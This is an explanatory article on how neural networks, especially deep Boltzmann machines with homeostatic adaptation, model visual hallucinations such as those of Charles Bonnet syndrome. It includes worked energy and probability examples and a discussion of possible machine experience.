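# Neural network models of hallucination and perception without input

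## Hallucinations, illusions and the networks that model them

A visual hallucination is a percept with no matching stimulus, such as a face, a lattice or a crowd of people that isn't there. Hallucinations occur in people who are losing their sight, people who have taken psychedelic drugs, and healthy volunteers who sit in front of a featureless field for about twenty minutes. Researchers model these states with artificial neural networks, which are programs that adjust the connections between many simple units as they process examples. Under certain conditions, a network that is receiving no picture settles into an internal state that looks like something from its training when researchers convert it back into a picture. The models are primarily hypotheses about the human visual system, but they also bear on the more speculative question of whether a machine that produces perceptual content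 by itself has anything like an experience.

### Hallucination, illusion and imagery

In 1758 Charles Lullin, a retired magistrate in Geneva with poor eyesight, saw girls aged about eight to ten dancing around his room in yellow silk with rose-coloured ribbons, though no girls were there. He recorded such visions in a diary, and his grandson, the naturalist and philosopher Charles Bonnet, based a theory on them in 1760. *The Hallucinating Brain*, by ffytche, describes both the diary and the theory. Lullin's vision of the girls fits the definition of hallucination that Reichert, Seriès and Storkey (2013) adopt in *Charles Bonnet Syndrome*: a compelling perceptual experience in the absence of an external stimulus.

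An illusion, unlike a hallucination, has a stimulus, which the viewer misperceives. In Edward Adelson's checker-shadow picture, a cylinder casts a shadow across a chequerboard. Two squares are exactly the same grey, yet the one inside the shadow looks much paler than the one outside. Mental imagery is what most people have when they close their eyes and picture an apple. They produce this sensory content themselves, usually on purpose, and do not take it for a real apple. The false statements called hallucinations in language models are none of these, because, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a plausible falsehood in text differs fundamentally from a human perceptual experience.

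In ffytche's scheme, visual experiences differ in where they appear (out in the world or in the mind's eye), how much control the person has over them, and how vivid they are. Hallucinations appear out in the world and are involuntary. People with Lullin's condition, for example, can neither start their hallucinations nor stop them at will. Imagery appears in the mind's eye and is under voluntary control.

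The boundaries between these categories are not firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* counts a tune that runs through someone's head against their will as imagery, and favours a broad definition (perceptual representation that sensory input does not directly trigger) under which many hallucinations would also count. Some philosophers accept this and regard hallucinations as images that have escaped the person's control, according to Dolcini (2025) in *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences*. Hallucinations can also be hard to distinguish from illusions. In polyopia, a patient looks at one object and sees several copies of it, which ffytche thinks could equally well be classed as either.

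He prefers to draw the distinction by brain activity. He and his colleagues scanned people with sight loss who pressed a button when a hallucination began and again when it ended. Activity changed in the visual areas that process the hallucinated content, such as face areas for faces and colour areas for colours, though the team had to take the positions of those areas from studies of sighted people. Illusions engage the same areas, whereas he thinks imagery mostly engages frontal, parietal and medial temporal regions. That claim about imagery is open to doubt, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as fairly uncontroversial that early visual cortex supports imagery as well as perception, so the neural difference may be one of degree.

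Hallucinations are much easier to tell from illusions in a neural network than in a person, because the researcher knows whether the network received an input. But the human definition also involves vividness and taking something for real. These have no agreed counterpart in a machine, so researchers can't check for them in the same way.

### Simple and complex hallucinations, and where they occur

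Researchers also sort hallucinations by content. Simple ones consist of flashes, dots, colours or geometric patterns such as grids. Complex ones contain people, animals, objects or whole scenes. Lullin had both, and his most frequent were simple, including swarms of whirling specks that he called atoms. The psychologist Heinrich Klüver identified four recurring shapes in his studies of mescaline (tunnels, spirals, honeycombs and cobwebs). Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ*, note that these "form constants" also appear in migraine, at the edge of sleep and under flickering light. They count geometric patterns as simple, but Altieri and Battaglini (2026), in *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, list them among the complex hallucinations of people with sight loss, so figures from different studies should be compared with care.

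In Charles Bonnet syndrome, people with impaired vision and no other psychological condition have visual hallucinations. These typically begin within days or weeks of a marked drop in vision, and each episode lasts seconds or minutes, sometimes longer. Patients often report that the hallucinated figures are sharp while the real furniture around them is blurred. Altieri and Battaglini give a pooled prevalence of 10.2 per cent among eye patients and 19.7 per cent among people with significant visual impairment. Simple hallucinations are more common than complex ones. Reichert and colleagues estimate that about half of visually impaired patients have simple hallucinations and about 15 per cent have complex ones. Most patients know that what they see is unreal, although up to 60 per cent are confused at first, particularly when the hallucination suits its surroundings, such as a stranger in a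 hat on the street.

Psychedelic hallucinations tend to differ from those caused by sight loss or neurological disease. Suzuki, Seth and Schwartzman (2024), in *Modelling phenomenological differences in aetiologically distinct visual hallucinations using deep neural networks*, reviewed reports from several groups and compared them on complexity, realism and how far the hallucination depends on what the person is looking at. The complex hallucinations of sight loss, Parkinson's disease and Lewy body dementia are mostly lifelike and arise spontaneously, and in the latter two conditions they typically show people or animals. Low doses of a psychedelic tend to bring distortions and lattices. Higher doses can bring cities, galaxies and human figures, but these look less like ordinary seeing and often grow out of something in view, as a face can emerge from the folds of a curtain. Many psychedelic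 visions therefore lie between hallucination and illusion as defined above.

The remaining condition is deprivation. A blindfold removes all light, while a Ganzfeld (German for "whole field") removes only the structure in it. In Shenyan and colleagues' version, participants sat facing a lamp with halved ping-pong balls taped over their open eyes and steady noise in their headphones. People in this situation report both kinds of hallucination, the simple kind more often. They know that nothing is there, so some authors prefer the word "pseudo-hallucination".

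It is doubtful that one explanation can cover all of this, and ffytche argues against it. He distinguishes three types of hallucination. The first follows loss of visual input. The second follows a failure of the brain's acetylcholine system and features figures and animals without the simple patterns. The third is linked to serotonin and, in his account, involves only trails, persistent afterimages and simple hallucinations. Psychedelics fit the third type imperfectly, because they act on serotonin receptors but can produce elaborate scenes at high doses, as Suzuki and colleagues report. ffytche's general point still matters for modelling, because a network that reproduces the hallucinations of sight loss does not necessarily explain those of LSD.

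The division by content also matters for modelling. A recurring spiral may reflect little more than the layout of early visual cortex, and simulations of activity spreading across that cortex produce Klüver's shapes. But nothing in that layout resembles a complex hallucination such as a girl in yellow silk. Reichert and colleagues argue that complex hallucinations require a model with several layers of learned representation, which captures structure in images beyond edges and local correlations.

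### Hierarchies, directions and two kinds of network

The visual system is arranged in layers. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, which responds to local features such as the orientation of an edge. *Behavior in Oblivion* describes the signals then passing to more specialised areas, including V4 for colour and another for motion. Other areas respond most strongly to faces, text or landscapes. Neuroscientists call this a visual hierarchy because later stages combine what earlier stages detect into something more abstract.

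A feedforward pass is one trip up this hierarchy, with no signal returning. *Measuring unconscious cognition* recounts an analysis of 48 studies in which Victor Lamme and Pieter Roelfsema found that activity from a sudden stimulus reaches most cortical areas of the brain within about 150 milliseconds. They estimated that this leaves each cell only about ten milliseconds to pass its activity on, roughly the gap between two of its spikes, so this first wave of activity has almost no time to pick up signals from areas further ahead. Top-down feedback comes afterwards, when later stages send signals back to earlier ones. From then on, activity in V1 depends partly on how higher areas have interpreted the scene.

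Artificial vision networks copy the layered arrangement, but many of them pass signals only upward through the layers. *The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* cites computer-vision systems as evidence that purely feedforward processing can do a great deal.

A network's learning task matters as much as the direction of its signals. A classifier takes an image and returns a label. During training, a procedure adjusts its connections until its labels match the correct ones supplied with the images. It learns P(label | image), the probability of each label given the image. It can discard details that do not help with that task, such as the exact position of a cat's tail, and it has no built-in way to get from the word "cat" back to a picture. A generative model learns the structure of the images themselves, which amounts to learning P(image), the probability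 of each possible image. It can therefore produce new images, and it can be trained without labels.

Hallucination research uses both generative networks and feedforward classifiers. Reichert and colleagues modelled Charles Bonnet syndrome with a deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network whose connections run in both directions. DeepDream, a common starting point for psychedelic imagery, uses a feedforward classifier and repeatedly alters the input image to strengthen whatever a chosen layer has already detected. Suzuki and colleagues coupled a classifier to a separate generative network, which kept the altered images realistic. These designs differ a good deal in where the "hallucinated" content comes from, and readers cannot identify that source from how closely the output images resemble human reports.

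### Analysis by synthesis

One long-standing explanation for why a brain would contain a generative model, and not just the classifier that recognition seems to need, is that images are ambiguous. A grey square on a chequerboard could be dark paint in bright light or pale paint in shadow, and the light reaching the eye does not determine which. The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the nineteenth century that perception is a form of inference from such incomplete data.

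Analysis by synthesis is a version of this idea in which seeing always involves producing a guess and testing it. In Reichert and colleagues' description, the sensory signal travels upwards and suggests an initial hypothesis about what is in the image. A generative process then runs downwards and produces the features the image should contain if the hypothesis is right. The system compares these predicted features with the actual ones. In related accounts such as predictive processing, any mismatch leads to a revised hypothesis, and the cycle repeats until prediction and input agree well enough.

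Bayes' rule expresses the same idea. Let *x* stand for the sensory data and *h* for a hypothesis about their cause. Then

P(h | x) ∝ P(x | h) × P(h)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". P(h), the prior, is the probability of the hypothesis before any data arrive. P(x | h), the likelihood, measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data. Suppose now that the eyes deliver nothing informative. Every hypothesis predicts the data equally well, so the likelihood is the same for all of them and drops out, leaving P(h | x) = P(h). What the system infers then depends entirely on what it had learned beforehand.

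If analysis by synthesis is correct, hallucination looks like a natural by-product of normal vision, because the machinery that helps to recognise faces every day can also produce a face from nothing when its output isn't tested against the input. *Compensatory hallucinogenesis across three neuropsychiatric disorders* also proposes that the visual system relies more heavily on prior knowledge to compensate for a degraded signal.

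But the formula does not produce a hallucination by itself. A prior spreads its probability over many possibilities, such as faces, trees and empty rooms, and an ideal reasoner without evidence would remain uncertain. For a definite figure to appear, the system has to settle on one hypothesis and treat it as though the evidence supported it. Altieri and Battaglini stress that most people who lose vision never develop Charles Bonnet syndrome, and that in those who do, the episodes come and go while the eye damage stays. Loss of input therefore makes hallucination possible, but some further mechanism must determine when it happens and what it contains. The network models are mainly meant to explain that mechanism.

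### Feedback and the question of machine experience

According to recurrent processing theory, developed chiefly by Lamme, the feedforward sweep of visual processing is unconscious, and a visual state becomes conscious when later areas feed signals back to earlier ones. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that, on this theory, a purely feedforward network stays unconscious however capable it becomes, while one with the appropriate kind of feedback might be conscious.

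In ordinary vision, the stimulus and the feedback both shape the result, and their contributions are difficult to separate. When a network hallucinates without a stimulus, the content has to come from within the network, and if feedback sustains that content, the loops that this theory ties to consciousness are largely responsible for it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) describes a minimal reading of the theory on which loops over internally generated data count just as much as loops over incoming data. On that reading, some very small networks would count as conscious. The theory is also contested. Brain-stimulation results in *Causal manipulation of feed-forward and recurrent processing differentially affects measures of consciousness* suggest that conscious perception also depends critically on the early feedforward sweep, although defenders can reply that later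 feedback needs the sweep to get started.

Illusions offer a different way to compare machines with people. If a network rates the shaded square on Adelson's chequerboard as paler than the unshaded square of the same grey, it has made a human error, which suggests that it treats shadows somewhat as human vision does. But the picture supplied nearly all of the content, and a single feedforward pass might be enough to produce the mistake. A network that produces a face without a picture has supplied the content itself, though commercial image generators do this routinely and few people would take that alone as a sign of experience. It is an open question whether producing content without a stimulus is better evidence of experience-like processing than susceptibility to human illusions. If it is, it also remains open whether the evidence lies in the content or in the feedback that produced it.

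## How a deep Boltzmann machine produces images from its own activity

### A predecessor that stored memories

The closest predecessor of the Charles Bonnet model was a model of schizophrenia that contained no images. *Pathogenesis of schizophrenic delusions and hallucinations* (Ruppin, Reggia and Horn, 1996) used a Hopfield network, a set of on/off units that stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between them. Each stored pattern becomes a stable state, so when a researcher feeds in part of a pattern, the units usually settle into the whole pattern. This is why such networks serve as simple models of memory.

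The group's earlier conference paper, *A Neural Model of Delusions and Hallucinations in Schizophrenia*, describes the mechanics. The network represents a small region of frontal cortex that receives memory cues from the temporal lobe. The connection between units *i* and *j* has the weight

w_ij = (c / N) × Σ (ξ_i − p)(ξ_j − p)

where the sum runs over all the stored patterns. N is the number of units, ξ_i is 1 if unit *i* is on in a given pattern and 0 if it is off, p is the small fraction of units that are on in a typical pattern, and c is the overall strength of the internal connections. Two units that are on together in a stored pattern therefore get a stronger connection. To model the disease, Ruppin and colleagues weakened the external cues, then raised c and the level of background noise to compensate. Up to a point the compensation preserved recall. Beyond that point the network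 began to settle into stored patterns with no cue at all, and the team compared this "spontaneous retrieval" to hallucinations and delusions. When they also let connections strengthen with use, retrieval narrowed to one or two of the stored patterns, much as patients' hallucinations often keep to a few themes.

Reichert, Seriès and Storkey later explained Charles Bonnet syndrome in a similar way, with a network that compensates for lost input and produces content that nothing outside it prompted. But the patterns stored here were random strings of ones and zeros. No unit represented an edge or a shape, and there was no hierarchy of visual areas. The network also lacked hidden units, which have values that the data do not supply and can come to represent features of the data. Without them, a network can capture only relations between pairs of units. Suppose that the number of pixels turned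 on among a particular three is always even. No pair of those pixels reveals this rule, so a network without hidden units cannot learn it.

Reichert and colleagues also mention that a standard Hopfield network is deterministic while a Boltzmann machine is random. But both hallucination models are random, because the units in the schizophrenia model also fired with a probability that depended on their input and the noise level.

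### Units, energy and sampling

A Boltzmann machine is a network of randomly firing on/off units with symmetric connections, so the same weight applies in both directions. In *Deep Boltzmann Machines*, Salakhutdinov and Hinton (2009) showed how to train a version with several layers. The bottom layer of a deep Boltzmann machine (DBM) has one visible unit for each pixel of an image, and the layers above it are made of hidden units. Connections run only between neighbouring layers. A positive weight makes two units likely to be on together, and a negative weight makes that unlikely. Each unit also has a bias, a constant input that makes it more or less likely to turn on.

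A unit adds up the weights from all the connected units that are on, adds its bias, and switches on with the probability

P(x_i = 1) = σ(Σ_j w_ij x_j + b_i), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. An input of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive input gives nearly 1, and a large negative input gives nearly 0.

The whole network has an energy, a number that depends on which units are on:

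E(x) = −Σ w_ij x_i x_j − Σ b_i x_i

The first sum counts each connected pair once. Energy is low when units with positive connections are on together. If the units keep updating at random by the logistic rule for long enough, the network visits each possible state with a frequency that depends only on its energy:

P(x) = e^−E(x) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution from statistical physics. Z is the sum of e^−E over every possible state, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The repeated updating is called Gibbs sampling. A Boltzmann machine can move from one low-energy state to another, whereas a standard Hopfield network settles into the nearest one and stays there.

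### A three-unit example

A small example network has one pixel, one middle unit above it and one top unit above that. The pixel is connected to the middle unit, and the middle unit to the top unit, each with weight 2. The biases are −1 for the pixel, −2 for the middle unit and −1 for the top unit. When all three are on, the energy is −2 − 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 0. The same calculation gives the energies of the other seven states.

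| Pixel | Middle | Top | Energy | e^−E | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0 | 1.000 | 0.267 |
| on | on | on | 0 | 1.000 | 0.267 |
| on | off | off | 1 | 0.368 | 0.098 |
| off | off | on | 1 | 0.368 | 0.098 |
| on | on | off | 1 | 0.368 | 0.098 |
| off | on | on | 1 | 0.368 | 0.098 |
| off | on | off | 2 | 0.135 | 0.036 |
| on | off | on | 2 | 0.135 | 0.036 |

The values of e^−E add up to Z = 3.742, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. When it runs freely, this network spends just over half its time either fully on or fully off.

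To show the network an image, researchers clamp the visible units (hold them at fixed values) and let only the hidden units update. Clamping makes some hidden states more likely than others, but it does not determine the hidden state. If the pixel is clamped on, four states remain possible, and the middle unit is on 73 per cent of the time. If the pixel is clamped off, the middle unit is still on 27 per cent of the time, and both hidden units are on together about 20 per cent of the time, although that combination usually occurs with the pixel on.

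The middle unit's firing probability is σ(2 × pixel + 2 × top − 2), which is 0.12 when both neighbours are off, 0.5 when only one is on, and 0.88 when both are on. The formula includes the top unit because the energy depends on it. Switching the middle unit on lowers the energy by 2 × pixel + 2 × top − 2, and in a Boltzmann distribution that drop determines the odds of the unit being on. A rule without the top unit would sample from a different distribution.

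The same holds for whole layers. A unit in the first hidden layer of a large DBM fires with the probability

P(h1_j = 1) = σ(input from the pixels + input from the second hidden layer + bias)

The unit responds only to its total input, regardless of how much came from below. Input from above can therefore have the same effect as input from the image, as it does in the three-unit network when the pixel is off and the top unit is on. In a feedforward classifier, by contrast, the image alone determines the activity of the early layers.

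When the pixels are clamped to an image, the hidden layers sample from the posterior, P(hidden state | image). Salakhutdinov and Hinton expected feedback from higher layers to help a DBM deal with ambiguous input. In *A Hierarchical Generative Model of Recurrent Object-Based Attention in the Visual Cortex*, Reichert and his co-authors compare the process with recurrent processing in visual cortex.

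A network of useful size has too many states to list in a table like the one above. Reichert, Seriès and Storkey described the first version of the Charles Bonnet model in *Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet Syndrome Induced by Homeostasis* (2010). It had 2,428 units, and its number of possible states has 731 digits. No computer can sum over that many states to calculate Z, so researchers rely on sampling. Reichert and colleagues set the hidden units to zero, then updated the hidden layers one at a time from the first to the top and back down. They repeated this cycle 40 times for each image. Units in the same layer are not connected to each other, so they can all update at once.

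### Learning in two phases

Training changes the weights so that images like the training images become probable. The rule for each connection compares two averages:

change in w_ij = α × (average of x_i x_j on data − average of x_i x_j when running freely)

Here α is a small learning rate, and x_i x_j equals 1 only when both units are on. In the data phase, the training program clamps the pixels to training images and measures how often each connected pair of units is on together. In the free-running phase, it clamps nothing and takes the same measurement while the network generates its own states. The program then raises a pair's weight if the two units are on together more often in the data phase than in the free-running phase, and lowers it if they are on together less often.

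Suppose the single pixel in the three-unit network is on in 80 per cent of the training images. In the data phase, the pixel and the middle unit are on together 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.58 of the time. In the free-running phase, they are on together 0.10 + 0.27 = 0.37 of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight between them rises from 2 to about 2.02. If the pixel were on in half of the images, both averages would be 0.37 and the weight would stay the same, because the network would already produce that pairing as often as it occurs in the data phase.

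The rule appeals to neuroscientists because each connection needs information only from the two units it joins. The free-running phase also has an obvious biological analogy, and Reichert and colleagues suggest that it could explain why people dream. But a large network may have to run for a very long time before its free-running averages are reliable, and the original algorithm from the 1980s was too slow to be practical.

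Layer-by-layer training avoids much of this. The program first trains the pixels and the first hidden layer as a separate two-layer network. It then treats the first hidden layer's activity as data and trains the second hidden layer to generate it, and so on up the layers. For each pair of layers, it can use a shortcut called contrastive divergence, which starts the "free" phase from a training image and stops after one or a few steps. A persistent version starts each run where the previous one ended, and Salakhutdinov and Hinton call the states it keeps running "fantasy" particles.

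Stacking the trained pairs into a DBM requires a correction, because the first hidden layer would otherwise receive full-strength input from both the image and the second hidden layer. The second layer's activity depends on the same image, so the same evidence would count twice. Salakhutdinov and Hinton changed how they trained the lowest and highest pairs and halved the weights of any pairs in between. They then trained the assembled network as a whole. To see what it had learned, they let it run with the pixels free for 100,000 steps, and it produced recognisable handwritten digits.

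In both their 2010 and 2013 papers, Reichert and colleagues trained each pair of layers separately and skipped the training of the whole network. They used one-step contrastive divergence for simple shapes, with 30 passes through the training set, and a five-step persistent version for handwritten digits. Their networks were therefore not the best DBMs that could have been built at the time. As a classifier, the digit network mislabelled 7 per cent of images, against about 1 per cent for the best networks of this type. However, the researchers were not aiming for accurate classification, and a network can represent digits well enough to generate them without classifying them especially well.

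### The networks and their training images

The 2010 network had 20 × 20 visible units and three hidden layers of 26 × 26 units each. Each unit in the first hidden layer was connected to a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, about an eighth of the image. Each unit in the second was connected to a 13 × 13 patch of the first, and each unit in the third to the whole of the second. The patch that feeds a unit, called its receptive field, thus grows from layer to layer, as it does along the human visual hierarchy. A first-layer unit can respond to a corner or a short edge but cannot detect a whole triangle. When Reichert and colleagues trained a network without the top layer, the network failed to learn to generate the shapes.

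The training set contained 60,000 black-and-white images, each showing one triangle pointing up, one triangle pointing down or one square at a random position. For the 2013 paper, Reichert and colleagues used two sizes of each shape, making six categories. They also trained a separate network on 6,000 examples of each digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

Shapes are easy to score, and because they appear all over the image, researchers can use them to test what happens when only part of the visual field loses input. But there are so few possible shape images that the training set included them all, so a network that produces a perfect triangle may only be reproducing a training image. Handwritten digits vary much more, so only the MNIST network can show whether the model generates examples it has never seen.

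The images in both sets are much simpler than the faces and costumed figures that patients describe. Reichert and colleagues still call the hallucinations complex, which is fair if the word refers to the layered representations behind the pictures and not to the pictures themselves. Other researchers have since extended the approach to new kinds of data. *Modeling correlations in spontaneous activity of visual cortex* (2013) uses continuous values instead of on/off pixels, and *Tactile Hallucinations on Artificial Skin Induced by Homeostasis* (2019) applies the approach to touch.

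### Turning a hidden state into a picture

When Salakhutdinov and Hinton's network generated digits, its pixels were free to change, so the digits appeared in the visible layer. In the hallucination experiments, the visible layer represents an early stage of visual processing, and the researchers keep it clamped throughout, for example to a blank image, so no picture can form there. The network instead produces patterns of on and off units in its hidden layers, and nobody can tell by looking at 676 hidden units whether they represent a triangle.

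Reichert and colleagues decode the hidden state with a copy of the trained network. To decode the top layer, they set the copy's top layer to the same pattern, then compute each lower layer's activity from the layer above alone, down to the pixels in a single pass. The pass uses firing probabilities instead of random on/off values, so the result is a fairly clean greyscale image. They decode each hidden layer separately, which gives three images for one moment of network activity. The copy keeps its trained biases even when the experiment changes the original network's excitability, as in the simulations of sight loss.

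A middle layer normally receives input from the layers above and below it. During decoding it receives none from below, so the researchers double the weights from above to compensate. In the three-unit network, decoding an active top unit gives the middle unit an input of 2 × 2 − 2 = 2 and an activation of 0.88, the same as if the pixel were also on. Doubling the weights in effect assumes that the lower layer supplies the same input as the upper one, even if the real pixel is clamped off. The decoded image therefore shows what the chosen layer would generate if the layers below were consistent with it, regardless of their actual states at that moment.

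The "hallucinated image" is a picture the researchers decode from the network's hidden state. The network never receives this picture, and its activity would be the same if nobody decoded it. The decoder is reliable when the right answer is known. When Reichert and colleagues showed the 2010 network intact training images and decoded its top layer, the results matched the originals with an average score of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. This is good evidence that a clear triangle decoded during blank input reflects a state much like the one a real triangle produces.

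The interpretation of indistinct images is less certain. For the shapes, the researchers compare the decoded image with every template and take the best match as the content of the hallucination, so even a blurred image is assigned a shape. For the digits, they use a copy of the network with an added classification unit and treat its confidence in the most likely digit as a measure of image quality. Low-scoring images often looked like poorly formed digits or mixtures of two, and Reichert and colleagues note that a person's judgment of both the digit and its quality might differ from the classifier's output.

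## How loss of input causes hallucinations in the Charles Bonnet model

A trained deep Boltzmann machine starts to hallucinate only after its hidden units have adjusted to the loss of input. When Reichert and colleagues clamped the pixels to a blank image, the images they decoded from the hidden layers immediately afterwards were also blank. Without input, the hidden units fire less than they did on the training images. Each unit then gradually becomes more excitable, in proportion to how far its firing has fallen, until the units can keep one another active without input from the pixels. Shapes and digits like those in the training set then reappear in the hidden layers.

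The blank image represents missing signals rather than a view of something black. The visible layer models an early stage of visual processing, so a layer of zeros means that this stage is no longer active.

### The homeostatic rule

Living neurons adjust in a similar way. In homeostatic plasticity, a neuron slowly changes its own excitability to restore its usual firing rate. It may track its activity through its internal calcium level, and it can respond by strengthening all its incoming synapses together or by altering the ion channels in its membrane. Experimenters have observed both responses over hours to days, including after sensory deprivation. In the model, one simple rule takes the place of all this and changes only the unit's bias:

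change in b_i = η × (p_i − a_i)

Here p_i is the unit's target, its average firing over all the training images after training. Its current average is a_i, and η is the adaptation rate. In the 2013 simulations, each iteration measured a_i over 100 trials of 50 sampling cycles each, then changed every bias once. Reichert and colleagues set η to 0.1 for the shapes and 0.04 for the digits, and report that the exact value did not affect the overall results. The connection weights stay fixed after training, so the rule adds no new knowledge of images. Each unit needs only its own average, which makes the rule biologically plausible.

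By the logistic rule, an isolated unit with a target firing probability of 0.10 fires at that rate when its net input, including its bias, is about −2.2. If sight loss lowers the net input to −4.2, the unit fires with probability σ(−4.2) = 0.015, and the first change in its bias is 0.1 × (0.10 − 0.015) = 0.0085. That raises the net input only to about −4.19, which has almost no effect on firing. The steps get smaller as the firing probability approaches the target. The unit takes about 135 steps to make up half of the lost input and about 420 to reach a firing probability of 0.09, with no sudden jump along the way.

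Losing input doesn't always reduce firing in a Boltzmann machine, because its weights can be negative as well as positive. In the 2010 version, some units fired more after the loss, and the rule made them less excitable. For the 2013 version, Reichert and colleagues gave the units negative biases before training, which encouraged them to stay off most of the time and switch on only to signal something in the image. Blank input then generally lowered activity, as it does in deprived cortex, and these networks went on to hallucinate, as the 2010 ones had.

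### Recovery from damaged images

The rule helps while some input remains. Reichert and colleagues turned 65 per cent of the pixels in each image black and let the network adapt to a stream of these damaged images. For the digits, they used examples the network had not seen in training. Activity fell sharply in all three hidden layers, and a classifier became much less accurate at identifying the object decoded from the top layer. As the biases adapted, activity returned to normal and accuracy came close to its original level. For the shapes in the 2010 paper, the average match between the decoded image and the original fell from 0.98 to 0.46 when the damage began, then rose to about 0.9 with adaptation.

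The recovery is surprisingly good for such a crude rule, which restores only each unit's average firing over many images and has no information about which shape is present at any moment. This may explain why a healthy brain would have this kind of plasticity, and on this account hallucination is a side effect of a useful process. But the simulated damage was easier to recover from than much eye disease. Pixels disappeared at random across the image, so every part of a triangle left some trace, whereas macular degeneration tends to remove the centre of the visual field and leave the edges.

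### Blank input and sudden hallucinations

To simulate profound sight loss, Reichert and colleagues clamped the pixels to a blank image and ran the same adaptation. For many iterations, the biases rose and activity increased slowly, but no hallucinations appeared. In the 2010 network, there were still none after the biases had changed by 0.5 on average. Then images emerged abruptly, and soon some of them matched the training shapes almost perfectly. At the same point, activity began to recover much faster, and each layer's average eventually returned to its original level.

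The change can be so sudden because small rises in bias add up across the units in a pattern. In the network's energy formula, raising a unit's bias by *s* lowers the energy of every state in which that unit is on by *s*. If *n* units are on together and all their biases have risen by *s*, the energy of that state falls by *ns*, and the state becomes e^(ns) times more probable relative to complete silence. For an isolated unit and a rise of 0.1, this factor is only 1.1, so the unit recovers smoothly. For a learned pattern involving 100 units, it is about 22,000. If such a pattern is at first 22,000 times less probable than silence, a rise of 0.1 in the biases makes the two equally probable, and another 0.1 makes the pattern 22,000 times more probable. A real network has many competing patterns and its biases do not rise evenly, but the effects of the rises still multiply across the units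 in a pattern.

The formula also suggests why the network produces shapes and not noise. The higher biases raise the input to a random set of 100 units as much as to the 100 units that represent a triangle, but training has given only the triangle's units strong positive connections to one another. Reichert and colleagues had thought noise was possible, since each unit adjusts separately and could in principle have returned to its target activity through meaningless firing, but the decoded images ruled this out. The hallucinations also helped restore activity, which is why the recovery sped up when they began.

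A single trained network hallucinated several kinds of shape or digit in different trials, along with blurred or mixed images, some of which were only transitional. In the 2010 model, the average quality was 0.83 after 40 cycles and 0.88 after 200. Most patients likewise see different things in different episodes. The variety follows from the rule because different groups of units represent different images, and a group can reach its target only if its own images appear some of the time.

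It is less clear whether patients are seeing memories. ffytche cites a survey in which 46 of 60 people with Charles Bonnet syndrome found no personal relevance in their hallucinations, and he argues that the content consists of generic fragments of visual processing, such as faces with exaggerated eyes or teeth. That fits better with a network that has learned what digits generally look like than with one that stores particular digits. But the survey is weak evidence that the hallucinations aren't memories, because people also remember many things with no personal relevance.

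### The delay after sight loss

Reichert and colleagues regard the silent period as one of the model's successes. They cite reports that hallucinations begin hours to days after abrupt loss of vision, which is about how long homeostatic plasticity takes. Later evidence suggests that the timing matches less closely. *Functional MRI study in a case of Charles Bonnet syndrome* (2019) describes a 62-year-old man whose hallucinations began a month after he lost vision in his better eye. In *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome* (2025), daSilva Morgan, Collerton and colleagues studied 19 people with the condition, whose hallucinations had started anywhere from immediately to 19 years after their sight loss.

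The long delays are compatible with the model because many eye diseases progress slowly, and the damaged-image simulation suggests that adaptation could keep vision usable for years before a further loss causes hallucinations. Immediate onset is harder to explain by a process that takes hours or days, unless the cortex had already adapted to earlier damage. The simulations predict a delay but not its length, because an iteration of the model does not correspond to a particular length of time. Delays of a day and of 19 years therefore both fit the model, but neither gives it much support.

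Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet syndrome often become less frequent over time. The homeostatic rule alone would not produce this decline, because it maintains whatever activity meets its targets. Reichert and colleagues attribute the decline to the slower process of learning. When they let the weights keep changing while the input stayed blank, the network learned to generate blank images and could no longer hallucinate. On this account, the cortex first compensates for the change in its input and later adapts to it. No one has shown that this happens in patients whose hallucinations fade.

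### Losing half of the visual field

Eye disease and brain injury often remove only part of the visual field, and some patients see hallucinations only in the blind part, though clinical reports conflict on how common this is. Reichert and colleagues blanked the top half of every image, let the shapes network adapt, and then tested it on completely blank images so that no real object could influence the result. The hallucinated shapes appeared only in the top half. Units that still received normal input from the lower half changed their biases little, so the adaptation occurred mainly in units that had lost their input.

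A network that had lost all its input hallucinated mostly large shapes, possibly because large shapes activate more units and so restore activity faster. The network with half its input hallucinated mostly small shapes, and all its large ones were downward-pointing triangles, the only large shape that mostly fitted into the blind region. In the 2010 version, Reichert and colleagues blanked a nine-pixel-wide strip on the right, which was too narrow for a triangle but wide enough for a square. The network then hallucinated squares far more often than other shapes, although squares had been the rarest hallucination when it lost all its input.

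Some patients see "Lilliputian" hallucinations, in which people or objects are much too small for their surroundings. A common explanation is that the hallucination has a fixed size on the retina's map of the world and looks tiny when it falls on a nearby surface. The simulations suggest instead that if the visual system tends to produce whole objects, a small blind area can hold only small ones. Reichert and colleagues therefore predict that miniature hallucinations should be more common in patients with smaller blind areas. The man in the 2019 case report saw "moving red and blue miniature cartoons", and the damage in one eye affected mainly the upper or lower part of its field, but one case cannot establish a correlation. Researchers could test the prediction by measuring blind areas and hallucinated objects in a larger group.

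### Silencing individual layers

Complex hallucinations seem to depend on the higher visual areas, known as association cortex. Damage to early visual areas can lead to them, but damage that includes association cortex seems to prevent them. Reichert and colleagues compared these effects with those of three changes to their network.

The network without a top layer could not hallucinate whole shapes such as triangles, which matches the clinical pattern. The match is somewhat trivial, because this network had never learned to generate whole shapes and so could not produce them under any conditions.

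To simulate permanent damage to early visual cortex, they then clamped the first hidden layer of a complete network to zero from the start. The remaining layers adapted, and hallucinations emerged much as they had with blank input, so the first hidden layer is not necessary for hallucinations to develop.

In the last experiment, the network had adapted to blank input with all its layers intact and was hallucinating. When the researchers temporarily silenced the first hidden layer, the hallucinations stopped. The upper layers had adapted together with the first layer, so they needed it to produce hallucinations, although they could have produced them without it if they had adapted alone.

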